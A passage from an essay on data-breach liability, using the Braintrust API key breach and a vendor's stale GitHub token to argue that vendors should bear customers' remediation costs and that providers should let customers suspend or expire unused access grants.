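At present, customers do much of the work of responding to a breach. Braintrust discovered its breach on 4 May and emailed customers the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Those customers then had to create new keys, install them in every program that used the old ones and check their bills.

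There is a good case for making the vendor pay when its own credentials caused the breach. Klue could easily have retired its old GitHub token, but its customers could not see it. If Klue had expected to pay for its customers' investigations and replacement work, it would have had a stronger reason to look for old credentials.

Liability could discourage vendors from warning customers. Braintrust warned every customer with a stored provider key as a precaution. A vendor that had to pay for every key replacement might wait for proof, and thieves can test a stolen key within half an hour. To discourage delay, a contract could make the vendor pay more if it warns customers late. A small vendor may still be unable to pay, and some will close after a serious breach, as Zeabur is doing.

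Customers should probably review their own grants and delete their own old data, since only they know what they still need. Providers such as Google, Microsoft and Salesforce could make this easier by letting customers suspend any grant and restore it without asking the vendor to reconnect. They could also end unused access by default and let customers request exceptions. Companies with rare but legitimate jobs, such as a yearly export, would then have to renew their access or explain why it should last.
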